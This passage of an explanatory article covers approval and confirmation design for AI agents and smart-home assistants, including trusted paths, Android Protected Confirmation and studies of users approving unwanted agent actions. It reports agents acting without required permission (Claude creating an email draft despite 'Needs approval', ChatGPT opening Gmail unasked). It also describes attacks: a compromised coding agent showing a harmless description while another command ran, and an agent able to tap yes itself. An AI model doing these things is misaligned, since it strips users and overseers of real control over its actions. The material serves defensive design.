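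Microsoft has added experimental support for these labels to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant, and to its own software for building agents. The Copilot version doesn't yet cover every tool. GitHub's labels are also fairly broad, marking material from public projects as untrusted and material from private projects as trusted. An employee who pastes a stranger's bug report into a private project would therefore accidentally get it marked as trusted.

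Neither kind of label prevents harm through repetition. If an assistant may make payments of up to £50 at level 2, someone who reaches level 2 can move £1,000 in 20 payments, each of which passes the check. To catch this, the monitor would need to keep a running total. Costa and colleagues note that a policy can depend on the whole sequence of actions so far, but a designer has to decide in advance which sequences to forbid.

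## Confirmation on a stronger channel

Under the lowest-level rule, a kitchen speaker can't unlock the front door for anyone, including the owner. With *step-up confirmation*, the owner can still make the request through the speaker but must approve it on a stronger channel, such as their phone. When the owner asks the speaker to unlock the door, the phone shows the message "Unlock the front door? Requested through the kitchen speaker at 18:42." The owner unlocks the phone and taps yes, and the door opens.

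In the door example with invented costs, a burglar paid 20 to get a voice into the kitchen and 60 to learn the PIN. If phone approval replaces the PIN, the burglar must pay 20 for the voice and 750 to get past the phone, or 770 in total. Attacking the phone app directly costs 750, so the speaker is no longer a cheaper way in. The cheapest path is now the support line, at 200. This calculation assumes that the owner never approves a burglar's request by mistake.

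### What makes an approval trustworthy

*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) sets out what an AI agent's approval step should guarantee. A component outside the agent works out what the action will actually do and shows this to the user. The agent can't draw on that screen or answer the approval prompt, and the approval is valid only for that action. Leaving out any of these guarantees gives an attacker a way around the approval step.

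The approval has to come through a channel that the requester doesn't control. If a kitchen speaker shows the confirmation prompt on its own touchscreen, a guest can make the request and then tap yes. A code sent by text message fails if a thief has taken over the phone number, and a "yes" button on the lock screen fails if the thief is holding the phone.

The screen must also show the exact action and target. "Run the evening routine?" sounds harmless, but the routine may unlock the back door. When CaMeL granted door access to an attacker's ID instead of the daughter's, the owner would have approved a prompt that read "Give your daughter access?" The prompt would need to show the name that the lock maker has on record for that ID.

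An approval should cover one action and work only once. If tapping yes lets the smart speaker unlock doors for the next ten minutes, anyone who speaks to it in that time can use the owner's approval. The software should also refuse to open the garage with an approval for the front door.

Finally, the model must not be able to write the confirmation question or answer it. An assistant that can operate a phone's apps, like the one on the Doubao phone, might tap yes itself. Weng describes earlier research in which a compromised coding agent showed the user a harmless description while a different command ran. The vendors who received that report considered the problem outside the threats they defend against.

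An action on a door is easier to describe accurately than a computer command, which may run a program whose contents nobody has checked. Weng's prototype raised no warning for 10.0% of 1,330 documented ways to abuse ordinary programs. It also marked 87.0% of 28,798 everyday commands as impossible to inspect, so the user would have to confirm each of them. Trusting more programs would reduce the confirmations but let more abuses through. Weng tests only the description and the link between approval and action, and assumes that a secure screen already exists.

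### Why a spoken "yes" adds little

A spoken "yes" uses the same channel as the request, so the burglar could try to speak both. Walker and colleagues measured an 80% acceptance rate four metres from a closed door. If the request and the "yes" each had that chance independently, both would be accepted 64% of the time. The burglar could also try again, though the confirmation question may alert someone at home.

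Confirmation can also fail when the right person answers. In SafeBreach's attacks on Gemini, the user said "yes" to a harmless question, which caused Gemini to open a window. A written question that named the window would have been harder to confuse with another question.

### From the trusted path to user-driven access control

In the 1980s, computer security researchers used the term *trusted path* for a protected connection between a person and the trusted part of a computer. The US Department of Defense required one for its higher computer security ratings. A later example is pressing Ctrl+Alt+Delete before logging in to Windows. Ordinary programs can't intercept that key combination, so a fake login screen can't respond to it and collect the password.

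Digital signatures need similar protection, because a compromised computer could display one document and sign another. Weng traces the agent problem to this one and to its solution in banking devices and hardware wallets (small devices that store cryptocurrency keys). These devices send payment details directly from a protected chip to their own screen, so malware on the computer can't change what the user sees.

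Prompts also interrupt people. To avoid them, Roesner, Kohno and colleagues proposed in *User-Driven Access Control* (2012) that the operating system infer permission from what the user is already doing. For example, the system could provide the camera button inside an app, so that pressing it both takes the picture and gives permission. Two studies, with 139 and 186 participants, indicated that this matched people's expectations better than the systems of the time.

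*AWare*, a later proposal, objects that users still can't verify which operation their tap has authorised. The approach also depends on each action having a recognisable gesture. An "unlock" button drawn by the phone's operating system would work well, but spoken requests and actions that an agent chooses by itself have no button, so the system still has to ask the user about them.

### Android Protected Confirmation

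Google built a trusted path into Android in 2018. Google (2018) gave the example of a phone that controls an insulin pump, where a false command could be dangerous. Google's *ConfirmationPrompt*, its reference page for developers, describes how the exchange works:

1. During setup, the phone creates a signing key that works only for text the user has confirmed, and the pump stores the matching public key.
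2. When an app requests a dose, the pump sends it a random number that it will accept only once.
3. The phone displays the dose on a protected screen, and the user approves it.
4. The phone signs the displayed text together with the random number.
5. The pump checks the signature, the text and the number before delivering the dose.

An attacker can't reuse an old approval because the number will be wrong, and can't change the dose because the text won't match. The protection is meant to hold even if an attacker controls Android itself. The Android Open Source Project's *Protected confirmation implementation* requires the phone to show the whole text, keep notifications from covering it and prevent screen sharing. The phone must also ignore input for at least one second, in case the user was about to tap something else.

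It is unclear whether Google still supports the feature. The Android Open Source Project's *Deprecating the aidl for Android Protected Confirmation*, a note attached to an Android code change, announces that the project is retiring it. Phone makers found the protected screen expensive to maintain, and few app developers used it. The note suggests alternatives, such as keys that work only after the user has authenticated, but describes them as less secure.

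Another change removed deprecation warnings from the code. *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"*, from OmniROM, a project that builds its own version of Android, cites an "inadvertent partial deprecation" as the reason. This could mean that the warnings were a mistake or that Google had retired only some of the code. Google's reference page, updated in February 2026, still documents the feature without marking it as deprecated.

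A developer in 2026 therefore can't rely on it. The app has to check whether each phone has the necessary hardware and offer another method if it doesn't. A fingerprint check on an ordinary screen shows that the owner was present, but malware that controls the phone could alter the text the owner sees.

### What AI agents offered in 2026

Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in late May and early June for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. Four asked the user to approve actions at least some of the time. In its chat mode, ChatGPT asked about every action covered by a permission, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. In its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, they could not set any permissions, and ChatGPT opened Gmail without asking.

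Claude's chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though its "Needs approval" setting was selected. The chatbot's explanation was that it had inferred permission from the user's request. Claude Cowork, an agent that works with files on a computer, kept its access to a folder whenever the user reopened an old session. The researchers found no way to revoke this access within the app, so one approval could cover actions the user hadn't thought of when giving it.

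People can also approve an agent's actions on a separate channel. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer whose prototype sent sensitive actions to Slack, a workplace messaging service, for a person to review. He dropped it when Anthropic released auto mode for its coding agent, Claude Code, in which another model checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. He still personally reviews actions that affect other teams. In August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans, though the company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

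### How often people approve the wrong thing

Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code partly because of how people respond to permission prompts. Users approve 97% of them, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it.

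*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group decided on every action, and another saw only those that a model had flagged. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action.

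| Who was asked | Unwanted actions they approved when asked |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 86.4% |
| Yan's participants, asked about every action | 40.3% |
| Yan's participants, asked about flagged actions | 46.1% |
| Yan's participants, asked under their own rules | 66.8% |

The two studies measured different mistakes. Anthropic's command was plainly dangerous, while some of Yan's unwanted actions could seem helpful. Of the people asked about every action, 88.2% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 20.6% let it post publicly that they were travelling. Participants in both studies had little at stake, since Yan's went through a simulated day and Anthropic's weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that its automatic check works better than people do.

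Repeated prompts make people less careful, but they don't explain all the mistakes. Anthropic's testers already approved about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session, and about 95% after 50 or more prompts. In Yan's study, people who saw 10 prompts approved slightly more unwanted actions than those who saw 18.

Some prompts are hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions without being asked, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports involving both. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the file will do.

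Letting people write their own rules did not solve this. Yan's participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was already working. They then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they saw. This rate isn't directly comparable with the other groups' rates, because these participants' rules determined which prompts they saw, and Yan recruited some of them later, without random assignment.

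For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the approvals may only reflect fatigue. An assistant that stops asking after the owner has tapped yes five times could therefore treat a habit as permanent permission.

These approval rates can undo the benefit of moving the question to a phone. Suppose a burglar pays 20 for each spoken request and the owner approves a share q of them by mistake. If the burglar can keep asking, the expected cost is 20/q. At Yan's rate of 40.3%, this is about 50, less than the 80 it cost to get past the spoken PIN. To keep the cost at or above 200, the price of the support line, the owner would have to approve no more than 10% of requests.

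People may well be more careful about their own front door than about an imaginary trip, but the designer can also limit attempts. After one refusal, the system could stop accepting voice unlock requests until the owner turns them back on in the app.

An automatic check might reduce the number of prompts. Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its test, and the testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6%. However, the check looks for commands that are dangerous or depart from the user's instructions. "Unlock the front door" is an ordinary request, and the check can't determine from those words whether the owner or a burglar spoke them.

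### When the owner can't use a touchscreen

People who rely on speech because they can't use their hands may be unable to get into their own home if the door requires a tap on a phone. A face check may not help if they can't position the phone. But if the designer exempts them from confirmation, anyone can open their door by speaking.

Android Protected Confirmation shows how security features can exclude people with disabilities. Google warns that it may be unavailable while accessibility services are running. These services can read the screen aloud or press buttons for the user, and a malicious app with the same powers could press the button to confirm. The protected screen also doesn't support rotation, which could be a problem for someone whose phone is fixed sideways to a wheelchair.

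Google takes a narrower approach in Advanced Protection, an optional set of stricter security settings. On Android 17, Advanced Protection will remove access to the accessibility service from apps that aren't labelled as accessibility tools, according to Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026). Disabled users can keep the tools they need if those tools are labelled correctly.

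A paired device could replace the tap. The lock might accept a spoken request only when the owner's watch, or a tag on their wheelchair, is within a metre or two of the door. The short range matters because if the watch only had to be somewhere in the house, a burglar could shout the request through the letterbox while the owner slept upstairs. On Android 17, Advanced Protection also disables unlocking one device with another, so someone who needs that option may have to give up the other protections.

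An earpiece could provide a separate channel without requiring any movement. The phone would play "To unlock the front door, say 'lantern'" through the earpiece, and the owner would repeat the word aloud. Each word would work only once, so a recording of it would be useless afterwards. An owner who hadn't asked for the door to open could stay silent. This method wouldn't suit some users, including some with hearing loss, and designers would need to test it with people who rely on speech.

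For some actions, the system can impose a delay instead of asking for stronger proof. As with account resets, a bank could delay a spoken payment to a new recipient and let the account owner cancel it by voice. A delay is much less useful for unlocking a door, because the user is waiting outside.

Reversible actions need less protection. An assistant could move a file to the recycling bin on a spoken request but require confirmation to delete it permanently. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission prompts make clear whether the user can undo an action. Designers also have to consider consequences that reversing a command won't undo, such as a burglar entering before a door is locked again.
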